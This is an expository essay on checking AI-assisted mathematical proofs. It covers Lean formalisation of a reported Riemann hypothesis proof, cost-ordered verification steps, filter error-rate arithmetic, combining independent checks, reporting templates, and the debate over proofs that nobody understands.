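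The joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities certifies only the Riemann hypothesis and doesn't mention the generalised one. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this was still true on 26 November. The omission doesn't mean that a check failed. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks cover all five of the release's main theorems, including the three about Dirichlet L-functions.

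Experts had examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof existed, but Mathlib had no statement of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so the release supplies its own statements. These are only a few lines long and use Mathlib's definition of the functions. Rubinstein's verification page explains why they express the generalised hypothesis.

*The Twenty Lines* tests the three statements by removing one condition at a time. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Without this restriction they would be false, because some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. For example, if the weights are 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the function equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times zeta. The first factor is 0 at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. The usual generalised hypothesis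 also leaves these zeros out.

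## Combining the checks and reporting the result

Dozens of people helped check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days. Most candidate solutions never get that much attention, so whoever checks them has to decide which checks to run first and when the evidence is good enough. They then have to tell readers what nobody has checked.

### Which check to run first

Running the checks that cost little and reject many candidates first lowers the average cost. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that comparing a theorem with the original question costs $1 and rules out 20% of candidates, while an AI verifier costs $10 and rules out 60%. With the comparison first, the verifier reads only 80% of the candidates, and the average cost per candidate is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = $9. In the opposite order, it is 10 + 0.4 × 1 = $10.40.

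If the checks reject candidates independently, the cheapest order ranks them by cost divided by the share of candidates each rejects, lowest first. This figure is $5 for the comparison and about $17 for the verifier. An expert report that costs $500 and rejects 90% of candidates comes last, at about $556.

For one candidate solution, a sensible order is:

1. Compare the theorem with the question, try the trivial cases, and search briefly for an earlier solution. In the Erdős study, this comparison ruled out 50 of the 63 answers whose reasoning was sound.
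2. Test everything a computer can test, such as a construction, a numerical claim, or a lemma in small cases.
3. Ask AI verifiers for specific objections, using at least one model from a different developer than the prover's, and settle each objection.
4. Have a specialist read the strategy and the steps most likely to fail.
5. Formalise the proof, audit the result, and search the literature thoroughly before announcing anything.

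A confirmed fatal error ends the work at any stage. An objection that nobody has confirmed doesn't, because AI verifiers reject some valid proofs.

Formalisation is last because it has usually been the most expensive check, but it is getting cheaper. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describes an AI agent that searches for Lean proofs directly. It settled nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A careful expert reading can easily cost as much. If a trusted formal statement exists and Mathlib covers the subject, it makes sense to try formalising the proof before asking an expert to read it.

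This works better for famous conjectures than for ordinary papers. In a discussion that Rute (2025) opened with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow points out that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint. For a lemma like that, the expert might as well read the written proof first.

Other cases also call for fewer steps or a different order. A finite counterexample needs only the first two steps. If a proof consists only of Lean code, the audit comes first and the expert reads only the formal statement. If the question is ambiguous, emailing the person who posed it could save weeks of checking the wrong theorem.

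### Filtering a thousand candidates

With a thousand candidates, models and scripts can carry out the first three steps, and experts read only what passes. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how much reading is left. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, TNR the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects, and FNR the false rejection rate. Out of N candidates, pN(1 − FNR) valid ones and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) invalid ones pass. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives the number of solutions an expert reads for each valid one found:

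1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates with p = 0.05 and FNR = 0.05. The TNR values are those that voting and OSVERIFY achieved on research questions with a weak model.

| Filter | TNR | Valid solutions passed (of 50) | Invalid solutions passed (of 950) | Readings per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 950 | 20 |
| Voting | 0.359 | 47.5 | 609 | 13.8 |
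| OSVERIFY | 0.58 | 47.5 | 399 | 9.4 |

First Proof's referees needed between half and three-quarters of a day per report. At that rate, referees would need 10 to 15 days of reading to find one valid solution without a filter, and about five to seven days with OSVERIFY.

Better candidates help as much as better filters. If p rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the figure for OSVERIFY falls from 9.4 to 5.0. To reach 5.0 with p still at 0.05, the filter would have to reject 80% of invalid solutions instead of 58%.

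The formula doesn't account for the valid solutions a filter rejects. A strict filter with a TNR of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.5 would need only 2.9 readings per valid solution, but it would reject 25 of the 50 valid solutions. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections first, then try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible within that limit.

It is hard to tell whether a filter stays within that limit. In the example, OSVERIFY rejects about 553 candidates, of which two or three are valid, so an expert who read 60 of the rejected ones would probably find no valid solution. If the filter rejected half of all valid solutions, a sample of that size would contain at least one valid solution about 93% of the time. Reading a sample of rejections can therefore expose a filter that rejects a large share of valid solutions, but not one that is slightly too strict.

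A more informative test is to plant proofs known to be valid in the pool and count how many the filter rejects. If it passes 60 out of 60, its false rejection rate on proofs of that kind is below 5%, with 95% confidence. The planted proofs should be too recent for the model to have seen in training, and they should be written in the same style as the candidates, since a filter may pass polished journal articles more readily.

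Experts can read the remaining solutions in order of proxy score. The proofs they accept can then be formalised, starting with those that other results depend on.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose a candidate solution has a 0.3 probability of being valid, and a check passes 95% of valid solutions and 30% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 285 valid and 210 invalid would pass. A pass therefore raises the probability to 285/495, or about 0.58.

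A second check adds less the more it repeats the first check's mistakes. If it has the same error rates but its mistakes are independent, about 271 of the valid solutions and 63 of the invalid ones pass again, and the probability that a passing solution is valid rises from 0.58 to 0.81. If it repeats every mistake, the same 285 valid and 210 invalid solutions pass, and the probability stays at 0.58. Halfway between these cases, the second check passes 97.5% of the remaining valid solutions and 65% of the remaining invalid ones, and the probability is 0.67.

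The starting probability matters just as much. If only 5% of candidates are valid, passing two independent checks raises a candidate's probability of being valid to only 0.35.

With these error rates, a rejection is much stronger evidence than a pass, because the check rejects 70% of invalid solutions and only 5% of valid ones. A single rejection lowers the probability that the solution is valid from 0.3 to 0.03. One pass and one rejection from independent checks still lower it to 0.09. If a rejection comes with a specific objection, someone should read the disputed passage rather than rely on this calculation, because the rejection is much weaker evidence if the objection is wrong.

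The next table gives rough judgments of how much a second check adds, based on how the checks work.

| Pair of checks | What could mislead both | Value of the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one AI model | The model's misconceptions | Low |
| AI models from two developers | Errors common in the mathematical writing that both learned from | Moderate |
| Two referees who discuss the proof before reporting | One referee's mistaken argument | Moderate |
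| Two referees who report separately | Assumptions that everyone in the field makes | High |
| Reading the proof, and computing small cases from the problem statement | A misread statement, or an error that appears only in large cases | High |
| Lean's official kernel and lean4lean | Mistakes in the code that one translated from the other | Moderate |
| Lean's official kernel and nanoda | A mistake in the theory behind both | High |

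A referee who knows that three models and a colleague have passed a proof is likely to read it less critically. To make the checks more independent, it is better to withhold earlier verdicts until the referee has reported, and then pass on any specific objections the referee didn't mention.

When checks cover different things that must all be right, the least certain one limits confidence in the result. Suppose there is a 0.9999 probability that a Lean proof really proves its formal statement, and a 0.9 probability that the formal statement is the intended one. The probability that the proof establishes the intended theorem is then about 0.9. Running four more kernels would hardly change this, but having a second specialist read the formal statement could raise it considerably. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev calls wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody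 is trying to cheat, so extra effort should usually go into checking the statement.

### What to report

A reader who sees only "checked by AI and verified in Lean" can't tell which of these calculations applies. Elliot Glazer says in the same discussion that if an ordinary paper leaves one technical lemma to Lean, its referee may not know what is left to check. The report on a result should therefore break the proof into parts and list who or what checked each one.

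The Erdős problems website has guidance on increasing confidence in AI-written proofs, and in February 2026 Tao recommended using much of it for other problems too. He said formalisation was especially valuable, but warned that a Lean "certificate" can be worthless if AI produced it without supervision from a Lean expert.

Axioms beyond Lean's standard three are sometimes reasonable. Rute can imagine a proof that assumes an important earlier theorem because that theorem would be too hard to formalise, as the first Lean version of the unit distance disproof did. But Rute adds that every such axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". The report has to list each added axiom, along with the published proof it replaces.

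The Lean community asks for a complete project that specifies the exact version of every component, rather than a single file of Lean code, because code can stop compiling when Lean or Mathlib changes.

Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, builds much of this advice into its submission process. In *Palomar*, Tao (2026) explains that each submission has a short file with the formal statements, a proof of any length, and a file that describes the results in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the statements. A language model then judges whether the description matches the statements, which is a much weaker check. Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of peer review.

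In Palomar's submission template, authors must state how their work relates to each source, such as whether they formalised a published proof, adapted it, or proved a known result independently. They must also describe their use of automation and any review of the statement's fidelity, and identify the exact snapshot of the code. The placeholder answers are deliberately invalid, so nobody can accidentally submit a default such as "reviewed". The file of statements can have at most 1,000 lines, which keeps it short enough for a person to read.

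Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests disclosing AI use by function, such as literature search, proof repair, formalisation or drafting. This is more useful than saying "we used AI", because using a model to find references carries different risks from using one to write the key lemma. Guo would normally describe what a tool did rather than advertise the product, but the models' names and versions matter for checking, because a reader who wants a check with different blind spots needs to know which models were already used.

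The example entry below covers these points. Its theorem is true and well known, but its history is invented. A real entry would name the people, the models and the exact versions of the code.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Let a(n) be the number of ways to cover a 3 × 2n board with dominoes, with a(0) = 1. For every whole number n ≥ 2, a(n) = 4a(n − 1) − a(n − 2). |
| Earlier work | This is a known result. The authors proved it independently and then compared their argument with a published proof. |
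| Computation | A program listed all coverings for n = 1 to 5 and confirmed the formula. The code is public. |
| AI checks | Model B, from a different developer than the prover's, raised three objections. Two were wrong. The third identified a missing case in Lemma 2, coverings that no vertical line splits in two, and the authors added it. |
| Expert reading | One specialist read the whole proof. Another read only Lemma 2, without seeing the first report. |
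| Formalised | The theorem and both lemmas, each as worded in the paper. |
| Formal statement | A specialist who had not worked on the proof read the theorem and all 30 lines of definitions. |
| Lean audit | Lean 4.36.0, with fixed versions of Mathlib and the project. The proof uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator, the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. |
| Known gaps | Nobody has formalised the closing remark that a(n)/a(n − 1) approaches 2 + √3. One specialist checked it by hand. |
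| Contributions | A person chose the problem and wrote the formal statement. Model A wrote the proof and the Lean code. The human authors settled the objections and take responsibility for the text. |

Authors have the most reason to leave out the row on known gaps, but it is probably the most useful row to someone who wants to cite the remark. The row on AI checks also includes objections that turned out to be wrong, so that the next reader doesn't have to investigate them again.

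### Is a proof enough if nobody understands it?

An entry like this can be complete even if no person has followed the proof. Mathematicians disagree about what such a proof is worth.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results by how well people had "digested" them:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up in finite time.
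2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force. The strategy is clear: find an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one exists nearby. The paper still needs a proper rewrite.
3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis consisted only of an enormous body of Lean code.

AI did much of the work on all three theorems, and each has a Lean proof. Their order therefore reflects how well people understand them, not how certain the theorems are.

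De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that an answer without understanding is not a solution. They distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can share and build on. The two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. They accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty", but quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes for the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, on why it wants a proof: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

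After the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust, which is that a reader can in principle check an intelligible proof without taking anybody's word for it. In practice, very few people could do this for Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can recheck the Lean version. They have to trust the software and hardware, but not the author. For long proofs, the argument about trust is therefore weaker than the argument about understanding.

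Hales cares mainly that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on. A Lean proof serves that purpose even if nobody has read it.

The two sides disagree more about what "solution" should mean than about the facts, because mathematicians can establish that a result is true without understanding why. Many theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and their conclusions now hold without that condition, even though hardly anyone can explain the proof. A mathematician who wants to extend the method to other functions still needs to understand the ideas behind it. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years.

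Understanding has sometimes come before a complete published proof. De Toffoli and Duede mention Thurston's geometrisation theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces, a major insight whose published proofs were too incomplete for others to build on. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn called it a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Establishing that a theorem is true before explaining it avoids that problem and can make the explanation easier. When Anthropic's team shortened the Riemann proof, for example, Lean could confirm that the new version still proved the theorem. But even the shorter code doesn't explain the theorem, and someone has to be willing to write an explanation after everyone has accepted the result.

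If nobody has read a proof, we can trust the theorem only as far as we trust that it is stated correctly. This is a small concern for the Riemann hypothesis, but it matters for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on long definitions that nobody has read. A readable proof might have exposed a wrong definition, because its author would have had to explain how each group arises. Without such a proof, experts need to read the definitions before anybody can rely on the theorem.
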